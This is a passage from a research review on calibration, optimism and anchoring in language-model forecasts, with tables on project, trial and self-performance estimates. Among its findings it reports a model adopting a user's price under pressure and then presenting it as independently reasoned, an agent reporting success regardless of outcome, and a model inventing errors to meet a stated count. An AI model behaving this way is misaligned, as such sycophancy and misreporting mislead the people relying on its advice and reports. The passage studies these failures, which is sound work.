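A lower score after post-training was not always an improvement. Qwen3-14B fell from +16.1 to −0.1, which made its answers almost perfectly consistent, but Qwen3-1.7B fell from −12.4 to −21.4, moving further from consistency. Llama-3.1-8B rose from +1.9, which was close to consistent, to +21.9, although about 40% of the base model's answers were unusable.

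The Llama results fit the idea that training a model to be a pleasant assistant makes its predictions optimistic, but the Qwen results don't. Cho and Koshiyama suggest the difference arises because Meta's training rewarded helpfulness while Alibaba's gave more weight to truthfulness, but they have not tested this. Models in one family share much of their training, so the nine Qwen and Llama pairs are closer to two independent observations than to nine.

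### Context, warnings and recommendations

Adding one sentence to a scenario changed the estimates more than most of the biases described so far. Cho and Koshiyama added either a favourable detail, such as a founder's ten years of experience in the industry, or an unfavourable one, such as the founder never having started a company. Favourable sentences raised estimates by 13 to 15 points, and unfavourable ones lowered them by 7 to 10. The gap between the two versions was 20.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 25.8 for Claude Sonnet.

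Some of this movement is reasonable, since a founder's experience affects their chances, and nobody knows how large the adjustment should be. But a model often has only the planner's own account, so two honest descriptions of the same startup could produce estimates 20 points apart.

Telling a model to be less optimistic had a smaller effect. When GPT-5.4 was told that AI systems often overestimate good outcomes and asked to correct for this, its average estimate fell from 49.5% to 46.0%. Cho and Koshiyama say this removes about a third of the model's Skew of +10, but the average estimate and Skew are different quantities. Suppose a model answers 80% for success and 20% for failure when the true chances are 60% and 40%. Correcting both answers would bring Skew to zero but leave their average at 50%. Lowering every estimate, including estimates of failure, would reduce the average and so look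 like an improvement. The experiment shows that the warning changed GPT-5.4's estimates, but not whether it made them better.

When the researchers asked for recommendations in a pilot with seven models and ten scenarios, six of the models had a negative Skew, from −13.2 to −69.6. All seven had a positive Skew when estimating probabilities. For the recommendations, the models rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they would recommend an action and, separately, its alternative. In one scenario, a council could approve a plan for bike lanes as it stood or postpone it for further study. Cho and Koshiyama conclude that models become cautious when they give advice.

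The scores don't support a conclusion this strong. GPT-5.4's −37.4 means that its two ratings added up to about 63 on average. Lukewarm ratings for both options would produce that score, but so would a 60 for action and a 3 for delay. The two ratings also don't have to add up to 100, because the council's best option might be to amend the plan. The safest conclusion is that we can't tell from the probability of success a model gives how strongly it will recommend going ahead.

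### Forecasts of events that have since been decided

To find out whether models are optimistic, researchers need to average signed errors over many forecasts. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, did this for 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, counting "Yes" as 1 and "No" as 0. All three models overestimated the chance of "Yes", on average by 11.8 percentage points for GPT-4o, 7.1 for Claude Sonnet and 14.0 for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

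"Yes" can be a bad outcome, since a question may ask whether a war will start. The result fits the tendency to overrate whatever event the question names. But if most of the questions resolved "No", a model that stayed near 50% because it couldn't predict the answer would also give "Yes" too high a probability on average.

The lean was strongest on the 24 technology questions, at 0.249. Human forecasters had almost the same average error, 0.250, on the 16 of these settled before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. If people and models share an error of this size, asking a model won't correct it. But with so few questions the match could be a coincidence, and on the eight settled later, the human forecasters leaned slightly the other way.

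A fairer test of optimism uses events that the people involved want to happen. In Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026), *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, GPT-4.1 predicted whether ten chemistry students would get the next step of a problem right, for 630 steps in total. *PHBench* (2026) tested whether models could predict which startups launched on the website Product Hunt would later raise a Series A, usually a startup's first large round of venture capital. Fezzi (2026), in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, had four models forecast whether each of 675 late-stage cancer trials would run to completion.

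| Desired outcome | Model | Average forecast | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student gets the next step right | GPT-4.1, little context | 69% | 36% |
| | GPT-4.1, more context | 83% | 36% |
| Startup raises a Series A | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.3% | 0.78% |
| | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.5% | 0.78% |
| Cancer trial runs to completion | Claude Opus 5.5 | 65.8% | 75.4% |
| | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 67.3% | 75.4% |
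| | Gemini 3.6 Flash | 69.4% | 75.4% |
| | GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | 75.4% |

GPT-4.1 was far too optimistic about the students, and more so when it saw the full problem, the student's earlier entries and the tutor's feedback. Borchers and colleagues suggest that models learn from polished expert solutions, which leave out beginners' false starts. When GPT-4.1 had to answer yes or no instead of giving a probability, its overestimate shrank to 6 points with little context and 20 with more.

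Older models also appear optimistic about money. Chen, Green and colleagues (2024), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, gave GPT-4o up to ten years of monthly returns for unnamed stocks and asked for the next month's return, 10,000 times in all. Its forecasts averaged 2.2%, while the past returns it was given averaged 1.4% and the actual returns averaged 1.15%. The forecasts were too high partly because it rarely predicted a loss. However, its 80% ranges contained the actual return 76.9% of the time, so they were nearly the right width even though its forecasts of the most likely return were too optimistic.

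The newer models in the table were too pessimistic, but there is limited evidence that developers have trained the optimism away. Only *PHBench* compares two generations on the same task, and it covers one model family. It suggests that Gemini 3's training may have over-corrected for earlier overconfidence, particularly when the prompt states the base rate. Models of similar age can also err in opposite directions. *VCBench* (2025) asked nine models to pick out the successful founders among 9,000, of whom 9% had succeeded. The published scores imply that Gemini-2.5-Flash picked at least three times as many founders as had succeeded, while DeepSeek-V3 picked roughly an eighth as many or fewer.

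### Whether a project will be finished

The cancer trials are the most like ordinary projects because they are long, expensive and often stopped for practical reasons. In the larger set of trials from which Fezzi drew the test cases, 434 had stopped early. The reason given was trouble recruiting patients in about 28% of these, administrative, business or funding problems in 17%, and a treatment that wasn't working in only 16%.

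All four models underestimated the completion rate, by 4 to 10 percentage points. This counts against the idea that current models always expect projects to succeed, but their memory of the trials may have affected the result. When Fezzi removed the titles and registry numbers, Claude Opus 5.5 could still give the exact registry number for 69% of the trials. Between 30% and 53% of the trials that a model recalled as having stopped early had actually finished, so false memories could explain some of the pessimism. A model wouldn't have such memories about a new project. Fezzi also tested the models on 136 trials whose outcomes became final after GPT-5.5's training data ended, but that test measured how well they ranked the trials, not whether their average forecast was too low.

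Completion is also a lenient measure, because a trial that finishes three years late still counts as completed. A model could be too pessimistic about whether a project will finish and still underestimate how long it will take.

An average can also hide extreme forecasts. DeepSeek's average forecast was 8 points too low, but its forecast was exactly 0% or 100% for 85% of the trials. A sponsor who asked it about one trial would usually have heard that it was certain to finish or certain to stop.

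*LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) gives a reason to expect optimism instead. Scientists publish successes more readily than failures, so a model trained on their papers might overrate an experiment's chance of success. The paper proposes testing this on 200 to 500 clinical trials but doesn't report doing so. The completion forecasts don't show whether models overrate success, since a trial can be completed and find that the drug has no effect.

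The direction of a model's error seems to depend on what it is forecasting. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that a model's risk scores within a given domain were often consistently too high or too low. An organisation with records of its own past projects could measure this error and adjust for it. But a correction based on forecasts about startups might make forecasts about building projects worse.

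### Why a second model may not help

Asking a second model may not catch the first one's optimism. In Spiro's data, the three models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, so they tended to be wrong on the same questions and in the same direction. Some of this is unavoidable, because a surprising outcome makes every sensible forecast wrong in the same direction. But Spiro cites correlations of only 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

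*Unanimously Bullish* (2026) analyses how a shared bias affects agreement between language models. In its mathematical model, three language models each give a "buy" or "sell" call on a stock. Each call depends on a signal that all three share, some noise, and a common bias towards buying. As the bias grows, the chance that all three say "buy" approaches 100%, whatever the signal. The share of unanimous "buy" calls that make money then approaches the share of all stocks that make money. The proof doesn't show how strong the bias is in real models, but the same reasoning would apply to projects. If three models approve almost every plan, their agreement on a particular plan is very weak evidence that it is good.

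## How a number in the question pulls the model's answer

People who ask a model for a schedule often include their own estimate, such as "I think this takes two weeks". If the model's answer moves towards that anchor, users get part of their own estimate back as advice, including any optimism in it.

In the earlier example, a student expects to finish a thesis in 34 days, and a model would estimate 60 without seeing that number. If the student moves halfway towards the model's estimate, they end up at 47 days, still short of the 55 it will take. But if the student mentions the 34 days and this pulls the model's estimate halfway towards 34, the model answers 47 and the student ends up at 40.5. The advice then improves the student's estimate by only half as much. The student may also treat the 47 as an independent opinion, although it is partly based on their own guess.

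### Two ways to test for anchoring

Psychologists usually test for anchoring with either a comparison question or an unrelated number. Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, adapted both tests for language models. In the comparison test, the model says whether a quantity is higher or lower than a given number, such as whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, and then estimates the quantity. Other runs replace that number with a much higher or lower one. In the unrelated-number test, the prompt mentions that a slot machine stopped on 114 and then asks how many kilograms a pelican weighs.

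A shift in the unrelated-number test is clearer evidence of bias than a shift after a comparison question, because a number from a slot machine carries no information about pelicans. The number in a comparison question might be a hint, since people seldom ask whether something exceeds 2,500 unless that is a plausible value. A user's estimate of "two weeks" is more like the comparison number, and it may be a very good hint.

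### The anchoring index

The usual measure of the pull divides the shift in the answer by the distance between the anchors:

$$\text{Anchoring index} = \frac{\text{answer after high anchor} - \text{answer after low anchor}}{\text{high anchor} - \text{low anchor}}$$

Suppose a manager asks a model many times how long an office move will take. The median answer is 5 weeks when the prompt mentions 2 weeks and 8 weeks when it mentions 12. The anchoring index is the change in the median answer divided by the change in the anchor, which is the number mentioned in the prompt. Here it is (8 − 5) ÷ (12 − 2), or 0.3. An index of 0 means the anchor made no difference, and an index of 1 means the answer shifted by as much as the anchor did. Huang and colleagues put the usual index for people at about 0.4 to 0.6.

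The index doesn't show whether low and high anchors pull equally hard, so researchers also need answers given without an anchor. For the software professionals described earlier, the index is (300 − 100) ÷ (800 − 40), or 0.26. Their median estimate without an anchor was 160 hours, so the low anchor moved the estimate half of the way towards itself, and the high anchor only about a fifth of the way.

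Some researchers calculate the index from logarithms, so that halving an estimate counts as much as doubling it. This suits durations, but it raises the professionals' index from 0.26 to 0.37, so scores from different studies are not always comparable. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) lays out 2,430 versions of one anchoring test, varying details such as the distance between anchors and the treatment of extreme answers, to illustrate how such design choices can lead to different conclusions.

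### How strongly anchors move models

Huang and colleagues wrote 60 comparison questions and 40 unrelated-number questions with the help of a language model. They put them to 11 models, usually 100 times for each version of a question. They counted a question as anchored if the shift was statistically significant and also large, meaning an index above 0.4 in the comparison test or an average change of more than 20% in the unrelated-number test. These are the results for seven of the models:

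| Model | Average index (comparison) | Questions anchored (comparison) | Questions anchored (unrelated number) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.50 | 50% | 61% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.62 | 48% | 68% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.39 | 38% | 29% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.48 | 48% | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 37% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.28 | 32% | 15% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.32 | 33% | 5% |

The larger models were much better at ignoring unrelated numbers than at ignoring comparison numbers. This is encouraging, but a user's estimate is never as clearly irrelevant as a number from a slot machine.

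The unrelated-number scores ignore direction, so an answer that moved away from 114 would count as anchored. Huang and colleagues also compared prompts containing the slot-machine sentence with prompts that had no extra sentence, so some of the change could come from the distraction rather than the number.

Anchors can also shift a model's probabilities without changing the answer it prints. In *Anchors in the Machine*, Valencia-Clavijo (2025) measured this in six small open models, including GPT-2 and Llama-2-7B. He adapted the wheel-of-fortune experiment, using questions such as what percentage of United Nations members are Asian countries. For each prompt, he averaged every answer from 0% to 100%, weighted by the probability the model gave it. Raising the anchor from 10 to 65 raised this average by a median of 7.17 percentage points across the models, for an index of 0.13 (the rise divided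 by the 55-point gap between anchors). In the original experiment, people's median answer rose by 20 points, for an index of 0.36. Valencia-Clavijo warns that the comparison is loose because the human figure comes from a single question. Results varied widely between models, and Llama-2-7B sometimes moved away from the anchor.

### Knowledge and confidence

Much of the variation seems to depend on what other information the model has. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) reports tests of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B on general-knowledge questions and on questions about invented quantities. The median anchoring index was exactly zero for general knowledge and between 0.90 and 1.01 for the invented quantities, where the model more or less repeated the anchor. Repeating it may be reasonable, because the anchor was the only information in the prompt. Telling the model that it was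 in an anchoring test did not reduce the effect.

A new project falls somewhere between these cases. The model can't determine how long the project will take, but the description and similar past projects provide some evidence.

Whether a model resists an anchor may depend more on its confidence than on its accuracy. In *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models*, Owusu and Feldman (2026) found that models can resist an anchor when they are confident of a wrong answer and can give way when they are unsure of a right one. A model that sticks to its estimate is therefore not necessarily right. The result, which Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) summarise in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, also suggests that users will move a model most on unfamiliar projects, where they probably most need an independent opinion.

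Current models can appear almost unaffected by anchors when tested on factual questions. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) used 50 such questions, with anchors one and a half times too high or too low. When the prompt described the anchors as randomly generated, the average anchoring index was close to zero for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5, but about 0.95 for the small Qwen3-8B. GPT-6.1 Sol's score is weak evidence of resistance, because a preliminary check suggested that it could already answer too many of the questions correctly. Sonnet 5.5 passed that check, and these anchors still had no statistically significant effect on it. These results don't show how either model would respond to an anchor when the answer is unknown.

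### Anchoring inside the network

A language model processes text through a series of layers. To trace where an anchor affects the answer, researchers can run the model with and without the anchor, copy some of the internal values from one run into the other, and check how much the answer changes.

Huang and colleagues did this for ten questions on which Llama-3.1-8B had shown anchoring. The anchor mattered mainly in the early layers, and the words naming the subject of the question mattered at least as much. They concluded that anchoring is shallow and comes more from early word associations than from later processing.

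Owusu and colleagues found that this doesn't hold for every model. They gave four models 100 factual questions with nine possible answers each. One question had a correct answer of 27 days, with anchors of 15 and 49. A sentence about a slot machine supplied the anchor, and the control prompt replaced the number with a string of Xs, which rules out the distraction problem in the earlier test. The answer options ran from the low anchor to the high one, so adding the average shifts towards each anchor gives a rough anchoring index:

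| Model | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.08 | 0.09 |

The researchers then ranked the connections between the network's components by how much they contributed to the anchor's effect. In the Llama models, the important connections started mostly in the early layers, but in the Qwen models they started in the middle and later ones.

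The model used largely the same connections to process low and high anchors. About two thirds of the top 5% of connections were the same for both, and connections identified with one kind of anchor explained the effect of the other almost as well. Weakening these connections would probably make the model less sensitive to both optimistic and pessimistic figures.

Such a repair might not work after further training. With a low anchor, the top 5% of connections in the original Qwen model accounted for 92% of the anchor's effect. When the researchers used the top connections from the post-trained version instead, the figure fell to 29%. Developers would need to repeat the analysis after post-training.

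### How much reasoning helps

Some models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. The two reasoning models in Huang and colleagues' study, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, had the lowest overall shares of anchored questions, at 25% and 22%. GPT-4o, which answers without this step, had 27%. The gap is small, and the models differ in many other ways.

It is fairer to compare the same model answering in different ways. Huang and colleagues had two small models set out a standard for judging the question before giving an estimate. In the comparison test, the share of anchored questions fell from 38% to 19% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 43% to 35% for Qwen2.5-7B. In the unrelated-number test, however, it rose from 29% to 33% for Llama and from 35% to 50% for Qwen. Telling the models only to think carefully made both slightly worse overall.

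Other studies also disagree about whether reasoning reduces anchoring. As Jhang reports, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, found less anchoring in reasoning models during simulated price negotiations, whereas Lou and Sun (2026) found that anchoring persisted in stronger GPT models even when they reasoned step by step or were told to ignore the anchor.

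Reasoning probably helps most when it brings in other evidence. For a project estimate, this could mean listing the stages of the work or recalling similar cases. Reasoning can't do much without such evidence. gpt-oss-120B, a reasoning model, still repeated the anchor for invented quantities.

### When the user's figure deserves weight

Users often have information about a project that the model lacks, such as which colleague is about to go on leave or how slowly the client answers email. A model that ignored their figures would discard information.

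How far the model's answer should move toward the user's number depends on which is usually more accurate. Suppose the user's estimates are typically off by 2 weeks and the model's by 4, with unrelated errors and no bias. The best combination weights each estimate by the inverse of its squared error, so the user's number gets 16 ÷ (16 + 4), or 80% of the weight.

A biased estimate can still be informative. The thesis students studied by Buehler and colleagues made predictions that were 21.6 days too short on average, but students who predicted longer times generally took longer. An adviser who added 21.6 days to every prediction would have an anchoring index of 1 and would be right on average. A high index therefore doesn't prove that a model amplifies optimism. To determine that, we need to compare its answers with the actual times.

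One way to separate reasonable use of a number from bias is to keep the number the same and change its stated source. Jhang presented each anchor either as random or as coming from a reliable reference source. A sensible adviser should use the reliable figure and ignore the random one. This tests whether the label changes a model's estimate, but not whether the change makes the estimate more accurate, since all the "reliable" figures were wrong by the same factor of 1.5. Labelling a number as random may also weaken its effect without removing it. *Don't Look at the Numbers* (2026), a study of models that score images, found that a number's apparent purpose changed how strongly it affected the scores, but the number had some effect under every wording tested.

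### The closest tests to a project estimate

No published experiment seems to give a language model a project's duration, cost or risk as an anchor and measure how far its estimate moves. The nearest experiment is about prices. In *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations*, Cohen and Hage-Youssef (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini to price a new T-shirt, given the production cost, the target profit margin and competitors' prices. Without a suggestion, their median recommendations were $65 and $58. In other runs, the prompt added that someone, such as an intern, the user's manager or the consulting firm McKinsey, had suggested a price between $10 and $1,000.

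Both models moved towards plausible suggestions and gave less weight to implausible ones. Claude also gave more weight to more credible sources, as a sensible adviser might. GPT-5.4 Mini did so mainly when the suggested price matched its own. Making the financial details vaguer or leaving them out hardly changed the results. This is surprising if uncertainty makes models easier to anchor, but competitors' prices may have given them enough information.

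The timing of the suggestion made the biggest difference. When the user waited for Claude's recommendation, asked whether it was sure and only then mentioned the suggested price, Claude often changed its recommendation to almost exactly that price. The suggestion's greater influence looks more like sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user, than a sensible use of evidence, because the suggestion carried the same information as before. Claude also rewrote its justification as though it had worked out the new price independently. A planner who challenged an estimate in this way might get their own figure back with convincing reasons for it.

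A number in the question can change how many items a model lists, as well as what it estimates. Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, told six models that a passage contained an exact number of errors and asked them to find the errors. When the stated number rose by four, the four GPT and Claude models reported 3.3 to 3.7 more errors, while the two Gemini models reported only about 0.2 more. Told to find six errors in a passage that had four, GPT-4o found one real error and made up five. Yang notes that the models may have been following instructions. Either way, a manager who asks for "the three risks in this plan" may get three even if the plan has more or fewer.

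A good test would use finished projects for which both the planner's original estimate and the actual duration were recorded. The model would estimate each project three times: with no figure, with the planner's estimate, and with the same number described as random. If the model uses the planner's knowledge sensibly, the planner's estimate should bring its answers closer to the actual durations, and the number described as random should not change them. If both shift its answers equally, the model is anchoring. If the planners' estimates make its answers too short on average, the model is reproducing their optimism.

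## How sure models are of success and of their own figures

A model can be overconfident about a plan by overestimating the plan's chance of success, which is also a form of optimism, or by giving too narrow a range for a cost or date.

Most of the evidence on how sure models are of success concerns their predictions of their own performance, because researchers can run the task and check the result. This evidence applies directly to plans in which an AI agent does the work, and less directly to plans in which people do it.

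### Calibration and ranking

Suppose two agents rate their chances on the same ten jobs, and both complete the same four.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Stated chance on the four successes | 40% | 95% |
| Stated chance on the six failures | 40% | 85% |
| Average stated chance | 40% | 89% |
| Actual success rate | 40% | 40% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1.0 |

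Agent A is well calibrated, but it gives every job the same rating, so its ratings don't help a manager choose between jobs. Agent B is badly overconfident, yet a manager who gave it only the jobs it rated at 95% would have had no failures. With enough past results, a manager could learn how often B succeeds at each rating, but no correction would make A's ratings useful for choosing. AUROC, the usual measure of ranking, is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher rating than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

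Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) describe a milder version of Agent B in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* They asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling. They removed 13 that were already solved or unsuitable. The model settled nine of the remaining 87, although its ratings implied it would settle about 54.

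| Stated chance | Conjectures | Settled |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0% |

The ratings had an AUROC of 0.71, so they were useful for deciding which conjectures to try first. They were poor as probabilities, with an expected calibration error of 0.51 (the average gap between stated and actual success across the bands).

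The way the model chose the conjectures may have widened this gap. If it overrated some conjectures and underrated others, the ones it rated highest would include too many overrated ones. People have the same problem when they start the projects with the lowest estimates. But selection is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Khaitan and colleagues also found that the model repeatedly treated a plausible simplification of a problem as a full proof.

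### Accepting work when failure is costly

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested whether models can predict their own success and act sensibly on those predictions. In the first experiment, models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families estimated their chance of completing each of 1,140 short programming tasks, and attempted the tasks in separate runs. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most ranked the tasks by likelihood of success better than chance. More capable Claude models were less overconfident, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

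In the second experiment, a model could accept or decline a series of nine contracts, each for one programming task. It earned $1 if it succeeded and lost $1 if it failed. If $p$ is the chance of success, the expected profit from accepting is:

$$p \times 1 - (1-p) \times 1 = 2p - 1$$

A model that estimates its chance of success at 70% would calculate an average gain of 40 cents. If its true chance is 40%, it will lose 20 cents on average.

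The researchers chose the tasks so that a model could do about half of them. A model that accepted every contract, or declined every one, would therefore earn nothing on average, while one that accepted only the tasks it could do would average 50 cents per contract offered. The model could see the results of earlier contracts and learn from them.

GPT-4.1 learned very little and roughly broke even. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the time. Its ranking of the tasks hadn't improved, but it was already good enough that being more selective raised its profits. Every model remained somewhat overconfident, even after seeing its own failures.

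The models' decisions were roughly rational given the chances of success they estimated, so they lost mainly because they overestimated those chances, not because they favored risky choices. But the contracts stated what success and failure were worth, which ordinary plans rarely do.

In both experiments the researchers turned off the models' reasoning so that a model couldn't solve the task before predicting whether it could. Models that reason before they answer might do better.

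### Before, during and after the work

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model judges its chances of success better once it can see the finished work. One agent attempted each of 100 difficult software tasks, and a second agent running the same model estimated the chance of success at different stages. The second agent could read the code but not run tests.

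| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate after an ordinary review | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average estimate after a search for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |

Seeing the finished code did not help the models tell successes from failures. Their AUROC was between 0.53 and 0.64 before they started work and between 0.51 and 0.58 after an ordinary review, although differences this small could be due to chance. In one case, an agent gave a task a 45% chance of success because it wasn't sure of the exact name of a browser setting. The reviewing agent saw a plausible solution and gave it 82%, but the solution failed.

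Estimates made partway through were no more useful. Between a quarter and three quarters of the way through, Claude's average estimate fell from 58% to 17% and GPT's from 67% to 47%. They fell by about as much on tasks that succeeded as on those that failed.

Barkan and colleagues found the opposite trend in their third experiment, in which ten models worked through 499 software problems and rated their own chances of success after every step. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Reasoning models did no better than the others. The two studies' results may differ because Kaddour and colleagues used a separate agent and told it to look for signs of confusion.

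Models judge their own success better in web research, but only at the end of the task. In *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), five models answered difficult questions by searching and reading web pages. Their confidence at the last step separated right from wrong answers well, with an average AUROC of 0.85, but halfway through the AUROC was no higher than 0.60. Agents often dropped one line of search for another, so their earlier confidence was about an approach they later abandoned. They may judge finished research better than finished code because they can check an answer against every clue in the question, whereas code can look right and still fail a test.

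*Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) suggests another reason for overconfidence about finished work. An agent using business software almost always reported success, whatever the result. The software produced an error when the agent's code was faulty, but usually not when the agent made a bad business decision. An agent that treats working code as a finished job will miss such mistakes. In one task, the agent wrote working code based on the invented assumption that damaged LED boards had to be stored in a fridge.

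Models may also be more confident in answers that appear to be their own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) describes tests in which models rated their confidence in each of four possible answers to a question. Only one answer could be right, so the ratings should have added up to 100%. The totals averaged about 135% to 243% when the user supplied the answer and 198% to 315% when it appeared as the model's own, depending on how the researchers measured confidence.

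Favoring their own work doesn't explain all of the models' overconfidence about code. In a small test by Kaddour and colleagues, GPT rated its own work higher than Gemini's work, but Gemini also preferred GPT's work. Both models overrated the work regardless of which one had produced it.

### Asking the model to find bugs

The lowest estimates in the software table came from agents told to look for bugs before giving a probability. In one task, a one-line change failed after an ordinary reviewer gave it an 85% chance of being correct. The agent looking for bugs noticed that a later step would still leave out the new information, and gave the change a 25% chance.

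This instruction gave the best calibration for all three models, but they remained overconfident by 20 to 40 percentage points. It also raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52 per task.

Searching for bugs lowered GPT's estimates by about 11 points on successful tasks and 12 on failed ones, so it didn't help GPT tell them apart. A simple statistical adjustment of GPT's ordinary estimates worked much better, with a calibration error of 0.01 compared with 0.30. Claude's estimates fell by 16 points on failures and 8 on successes, and Gemini's by 18 and 5. This suggests that both models found real problems, although neither difference was statistically significant with only 100 tasks.

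Telling the models to look for bugs also made them agree less often, but their shared predictions were right more often. Before starting work, all three models made the same prediction of success or failure on 87% of tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right. With the bug-finding instruction, they agreed on 44% of tasks and were right on 38% of those.

### Training agents to predict failure

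Developers could also train an agent to give better estimates. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, to state its chance of eventual success at every step of a text-based household task. After each attempt, the model received a reward for each estimate equal to 1 minus the squared error used in the Brier score. A model gets the highest average reward under this rule by stating its true chance of success.

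In the main experiment, the calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the training version. Much of this drop came from the model learning that success was rare. Steps from successful attempts made up only 5.7% of the total, and the model's average confidence fell from 47.5% to between 8% and 16%. An agent that always gave the average success rate as its confidence would have had almost no calibration error.

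The model's ranking also improved, but by less. Over the first three steps of each attempt, its AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. It became better at recognising from the start which tasks it would fail, but not at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. In a second set of text games, it also became better at telling good attempts from bad ones, but only early in an attempt.

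Training did not raise the agent's success rate on the household tasks, which stayed at about a fifth, so the benefit would come from handing the likely failures to a person. These results may not carry over to larger models or to projects that last months, where an agent would have far fewer completed attempts to learn from.

### Too much time and too much confidence

The same kind of agent can overestimate both its running time and its chance of success. GPT-5.6 Sol's runtime forecasts were about three times too long on average, and Sol Ultra's stated chances of settling conjectures were about six times too high, though the tasks were very different. Both errors can occur together because an agent can stop working sooner than it forecast and still have the wrong answer.

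A long forecast also doesn't mean that the agent has allowed for difficulties. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked GPT-6 Astra to work for different lengths of time on the same tasks, it worked about 12 times as long when asked for the longest time as when asked for the shortest, but its score improved on only 23% of tasks.

The two errors don't cancel out in a plan. Suppose an agent forecasts 15 minutes of work and an 80% chance of success, but actually takes 6 minutes and succeeds 30% of the time. A person spends 30 minutes checking each attempt and starts another if it failed. If the attempts are independent, the average number needed is 1 divided by the chance of success:

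| | Agent's forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Running and checking time per attempt | 45 minutes | 36 minutes |
| Average number of attempts | 1.25 | 3.33 |
| Average time to a working result | 56 minutes | 120 minutes |

The agent overestimated its own running time, but the job takes more than twice as long as the agent's figures imply. If the agent keeps failing in the same way, the job will take even longer.

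### How confidence changes with the width of a range

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 11 models adjust their confidence enough when a range gets wider. The researchers gave each model a person's sex and current age and asked it to guess the person's age at death. They also asked how sure it was that the guess was correct to within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. They took the true probabilities from American life tables.

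The models were overconfident about the narrowest range, the one-year margin, where their confidence averaged 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. They were underconfident about the widest, the 20-year margin, where their confidence averaged 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%.

Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect, in which confidence changes less than accuracy as questions become harder. In the researchers' other tests, models were also overconfident on hard logic puzzles and underconfident on easier science questions. Across all the question sets, their confidence was 88% and their accuracy was 79%. A model that looks well calibrated on easy questions may therefore be overconfident about a difficult project.

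Reasoning models were much better calibrated on the lifespan questions. Their average confidence was 53.5% and their average chance of being right was 54.2%, compared with 66.5% and 52.8% for the other models.

Newer models also seem to be better calibrated on ordinary questions. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports that calibration error fell from 0.169 for Claude Sonnet 4 to 0.096 for Sonnet 4.6. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.069, close to the 0.053 of the one person who took the same test.

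### Ranges that models choose themselves

A planner usually needs the model to choose the range. Qin and Andriushchenko (2026), in *QuantSightBench*, asked 11 models for 90% ranges on 1,000 numerical questions drawn from the news, such as the size of the 2025 silver shortage. The models could search older articles before answering. About 90% of the true values should have fallen inside the ranges, but every model fell short:

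| Model | True values inside its 90% ranges |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.1% |
| Grok 4 | 76.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.6% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 61.5% |

Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company. The ranges were least reliable for large quantities. For most models, the ranges contained over 80% of true values between 1 and 10, but less than 65% of those above 100,000. Project budgets are often above 100,000, though a budget in familiar units may be easier to estimate than some of the quantities tested.

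The results are evidence of overconfidence but not of optimism, because they don't show whether the true values fell above or below the ranges. Models' ranges aren't always too narrow. GPT-4o's 80% ranges for stock returns were nearly the right width when it could see past returns.

Asking for a specific level of confidence helps. When the researchers left out the request for 90% confidence, GPT-5.4's ranges captured only 68.2% of true values. This isn't strictly overconfidence, because the ranges had no stated confidence level, but a planner who assumed they covered nearly every outcome would be wrong.

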